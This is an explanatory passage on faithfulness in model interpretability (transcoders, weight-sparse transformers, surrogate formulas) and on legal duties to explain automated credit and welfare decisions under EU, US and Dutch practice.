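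The most direct test is to change something inside both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. When they made the same changes in the local replacement and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of reasoning.

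Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 publicly available transcoders to see which features correspond to anything in the original MLP. They found that some features were each a near-copy of a single neuron. These were a minority of all features but accounted for about half or more of the activity in later layers. Only they reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and they accounted for most of the match with the original MLP's Jacobian. The other features may still stand for recognisable concepts, but they are weaker evidence about how the MLP works.

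It is unclear whether a learned replacement is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the most active neurons worked worse than a transcoder on every measure. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small learned correction to the neurons' combined output, the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder. The neurons still did worse at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean a better copy of the model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports that circuits made of neurons can perform as well as circuits of learned features at the same sparsity.

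Transcoders still have an advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was.

### Models with most connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem of faithfulness by making language models that are readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can follow them.

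To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove as many parts of the model as they can while it still performs the task well, and hold each removed part at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well.

The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal makes the matching mark more likely.

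Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone.

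Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to replace leading models. They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, by training the two with *bridges* between them. At each layer, a bridge translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's and back. In training, a calculation that starts in one model, crosses a bridge and continues in the other must give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

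The researchers tested the bridges by changing one node in a sparse model and translating the change into a dense model with four layers. When they switched the node for quotation mark type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Changing a node that marks lines ending in a colon also worked, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used one small model and nodes that the researchers picked by hand. They show that a bridge can transfer a meaningful change, but not that the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse one.

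The circuits can misrepresent even the sparse model they come from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller. He then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task: continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Training on stories would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, so pruning had in effect constructed the circuit.

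In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, so they must have used a different rule from the original.

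Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. He also set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but thinks that replacing them with average values, as Gao and colleagues did, may be more faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

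Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights instead of training a sparse model beside it. They approximate a table of weights W as the product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

```
W ≈ A × B
```

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that takes in a few numbers and affects a few others. When Yan and colleagues replaced one table at a time, each replacement matched the original as closely as a transcoder did and used less than 1% as much data.

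When the researchers replaced all 48 tables in GPT-2 at once, the errors accumulated, so they retrained the non-zero values to predict real text rather than to match GPT-2. Because this retraining aimed at replacement rather than reproduction, an auditor would have to check again how closely the result follows the original.

### A formula for one kind of decision

Copying a language model is much easier when the question is narrow. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes a linear formula fitted to the scores that Google's Gemini 2.0 gave to job candidates. Its inputs are characteristics of the candidates, such as their skills and level of experience. For these candidates, Gemini's scores were close to a weighted sum of those characteristics. The formula reached an R² of 0.90, and a random forest, which can represent combinations of characteristics, reached only 0.93, even on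 its training data.

This works because the researchers have already reduced the text to a few inputs that a person can name and the output to a single number, which a short tree cannot do for a whole language model. The small trees that predicted whether BERT would write "he" or "she" had the same advantage.

A formula with an R² of 0.90 can still be wrong about individuals. If the language model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula's typical error is about 3.2 points. When the formula puts one applicant 3 points ahead of another, the language model would rank them in the opposite order about a quarter of the time, assuming the formula's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The formula is therefore much better at showing that experience generally counts for more than some other characteristic than at explaining why one applicant narrowly lost to another.

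The study uses the formula only to summarise the average effects of the characteristics it recorded, and does not assume that Gemini calculates a weighted sum. If an employer submits complete CVs, the model's scores may also depend on the wording, the layout or an applicant's hobbies. The auditor would have to add these for the formula to show their effects.

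## Whether a surrogate meets a duty to explain

EU and US law often requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. A lender that cannot interpret its own neural network may be tempted to take the reasons from a surrogate, but a surrogate can closely match the network's decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them.

Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone from a list of poor postcodes and approves everyone else. Its analyst leaves postcode out of the surrogate, which ends up refusing everyone who earns less than 30,000. The table divides 1,000 applicants by postcode and income:

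| | Listed postcodes (network refuses) | Other postcodes (network approves) |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 30,000 (surrogate refuses) | 180 | 40 |
| Higher income (surrogate approves) | 20 | 760 |

The two models agree on 940 of the 1,000 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 94%. One of the 180 applicants asks why the lender refused her, and the lender replies that her income was too low. Her income is low, but the network would have refused her whatever she earned.

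### The procedure "actually applied"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score can count as such a decision even if another company acts on it, as long as that company "draws strongly" on the score.

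The main ruling on what the lender must disclose is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company. The company told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and showed her a score that indicated very good credit, so its explanation contradicted the refusal.

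The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the calculation is complex. If the company showed her a different result from the one its profiling actually produced, it must also explain how it reached the actual result. The Court didn't discuss surrogates, but the lender's letter about income would almost certainly fail this test, because the network never applied a rule about income.

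A full copy of the model would not be enough either. The Court held that sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender that published its network's weights, or a readable formula with 128 terms, would still have to write an explanation.

The Court suggested a simpler explanation, telling the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender can work this out by querying its network, which still refuses the applicant when her income is doubled but approves her when her postcode is changed. A surrogate can help the lender decide which changes to try, but the lender has to test them on the network, since surrogates' recommendations often failed when Guidotti and colleagues tried them on the real model.

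CK also wanted to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value it gave to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. That list would have given her something like recorded-score access. The Court of Justice did not give applicants a right to such a list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. A judge or an official may therefore have to check the explanation, and will need someone who can test the model.

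### A second European right, with little to apply to yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, such as when a person makes the final decision based on a model's output. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The right applies only where no other EU law provides it.

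BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, argues that the Court's reasoning about CK should also guide Article 86. BEUC wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. On that reading, a surrogate that gives the wrong main element also fails to satisfy Article 86. But Article 86 has no equivalent of the words "actually applied", and BEUC is asking for official guidelines because so much of the wording is open to interpretation.

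The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the right under Article 86 has formally applied since then. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

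In practice, it may be of little use before the end of 2027. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its network isn't yet a high-risk system. The amended Act also does not cover high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a credit model that a bank introduces today and never significantly changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

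### Specific reasons in American law

American law requires less explanation but is stricter about naming the right factors. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The letter about income in the example breaks these rules because it gives a factor that the network ignored and omits the one that decided the case.

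Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In this invented points score, where more points are better, they give different answers:

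| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Debt | 10 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 22 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 30 | 5 | 40 | 15 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method and income under the second. Both answers are lawful, and both are true of the score because an attribution always depends on a point of comparison. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. For an additive model, Shapley values calculated against all applicants give the same results as the second method. Lenders turn to surrogates for networks that combine their inputs, but the commentary offers the least guidance there, because these networks have no separate points for each factor against which to check another method's results.

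The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, used to address this directly. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau said that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. A second circular, CFPB (2023), concluded that lenders can't rely on the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect their real reasons.

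Neither circular is current guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* includes several items on AI credit refusals among the guidance withdrawn that month. The trade publication NMP reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty on 5 May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". Its number and subject are so close to those of the withdrawn circular that lenders should find the 2026 document itself before relying on the report. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change.

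From 1 January 2027, by contrast, banks in Colorado must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The refused applicant would see her postcode on that list, so she would learn more than she did from the letter. But she would also see everything else the network received, and the list alone wouldn't show which item mattered.

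### Surrogates inside the bank

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid losses and bad decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. Banks are supposed to check that each model is conceptually sound. Where examining a model's theory isn't practical, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A surrogate fits this description well, and it doesn't need to be exact for this purpose. If it shows that the network treats a group of borrowers strangely, the bank can investigate.

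The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank doesn't have to do any of this. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

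Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model without receiving its code, data or method should still understand how the model works and monitor its results. A surrogate may be the bank's best way of doing so. This puts the bank in much the same position as an outside auditor, except that a bank can usually query the model as often as it likes.

### What the wrong reason costs

The refused applicant might spend a year raising her income, apply again and get another refusal. If the lender has an old address on file, correcting it would get her the loan, but the letter gives her no reason to check. The surrogate can't explain why the 20 higher earners in the listed postcodes were refused, because it predicts that the lender approved them.

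A court that is given the surrogate's explanation misses the real dispute. CK had grounds to complain because her good score visibly contradicted the refusal. In the example, nothing looks wrong, because the applicant's income is low and lenders ordinarily consider income. A judge might spend the hearing on whether 30,000 is a reasonable threshold. The judge would see no reason to ask for the real procedure, so the lender could protect its trade secret without claiming one.

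For a regulator, the surrogate can make unequal treatment look like a difference in income. Suppose a minority makes up half of the people in the listed postcodes and an eighth of those elsewhere, and that incomes within each area are the same for both groups. According to the surrogate, people with the same income always get the same verdict. The network's refusal rates are different:

| | Minority | Everyone else |
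|---|---|---|
| Income below 30,000 | 95% | 72% |
| Higher income | 9.5% | 1.5% |

American regulators have also lost a legal tool for such cases. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. A new rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the test (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Two organisations sued over this and other changes on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless they succeed, a regulator relying on Regulation B will need evidence closer to intent, for example that the lender chose the postcodes because of who lives there. A regulator who believes the network uses income won't look for that evidence.

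PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve officials warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions.

The lender or regulator can prevent all three losses by resubmitting the refused application to the network with a different postcode, because this single query exposes the mistake. A surrogate can therefore help a lender meet its duty to explain, as long as the lender checks each reason against the network before sending it.

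### Two Dutch cities that opened their models

Public bodies have sometimes disclosed much more than the law requires. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by risk of fraud, to help decide whom to investigate. Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues obtained the model itself and the data behind it for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports. The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, using 315 inputs.

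The journalists had white-box access, but the model consisted of hundreds of decision trees, so they could not understand it just by reading it. They ran it instead, changing people's characteristics and comparing the scores. Being a woman, being a parent and not speaking fluent Dutch could all raise a person's score. Recorded scores alone could not have shown that these characteristics themselves raised the scores.

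The disclosure came too late to help anyone the model had ranked, since Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021. It also could not fix the training data, which came from past investigations and so covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. If officials had been more suspicious of some groups, the data would reflect that.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine that used 15 inputs to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions of the model to examine.

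The first version, trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city gave some of the training cases more weight to correct this, and the difference shrank in tests. In 2023 it tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped it that November.

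Officials could read Smart Check's curves throughout and see how each input affected the score. They could not see the bias in the curves, because there were none for nationality or gender. The city found it only by comparing errors between groups, which it could also have done with a black box. Officials also could not tell from the curves that the correction would fail on new applicants, and learned this only from the pilot.

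An advisory council that included welfare recipients objected to the project because its members did not want the city to treat applicants as potential fraudsters in the first place. Being able to read the model made that argument better informed but could not settle it. One clear benefit of Amsterdam's openness is that outsiders can learn from the failure in detail.

### Trade secrets and gaming

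Companies give two main reasons for not being this open. The first is that a scoring model is a trade secret. EU law protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A lender's model can easily meet this definition, and a competitor that obtained it would save years of work.

The Court of Justice accepted this interest in CK's case but didn't let it override hers. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion, because a court or authority must weigh the interests case by case. It also repeated that protecting secrets should not be a reason to withhold all information. Most explanations reveal little. For example, a lender can tell an applicant which of her data mattered without revealing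 its formula to competitors.

Many explanations together can reveal more about a model than a single one. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* demonstrated this with an attack that used counterfactuals to copy random forests exactly. A company that sends thousands of precise explanations therefore has reason to worry about copying, at least if someone can collect them. It could reduce the risk without giving false reasons by stating ranges instead of exact thresholds. The concern is weaker when the explanations go to a regulator, who can examine the whole model in confidence.

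The second reason is *gaming*, which means changing an input to get a better score without becoming a better risk. If applicants learn that the lender refuses certain postcodes, some may give a relative's address. The score then gets worse at predicting default, and honest applicants lose out to dishonest ones.

Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score uses inputs that affect repayment, applicants who try to improve their scores will pay off debts and stop missing payments, which is what the lender wants. This reply works for debt but not for postcode, because applicants don't become more likely to repay by changing their postcode. The gaming argument is therefore strongest for the inputs that are hardest to defend.

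Her reply is less convincing for fraud detection. Investigators often rely on signs that accompany fraud without causing it, such as an unusual pattern of claims, and a fraudster who knows the signs can avoid them. But the argument for secrecy only supports keeping some details from the public, not from auditors or courts. Secrecy also protects a score less than it seems to, because a broker who submits hundreds of applications can learn what works by trial and error. Someone who applies once can rely only on the letter.
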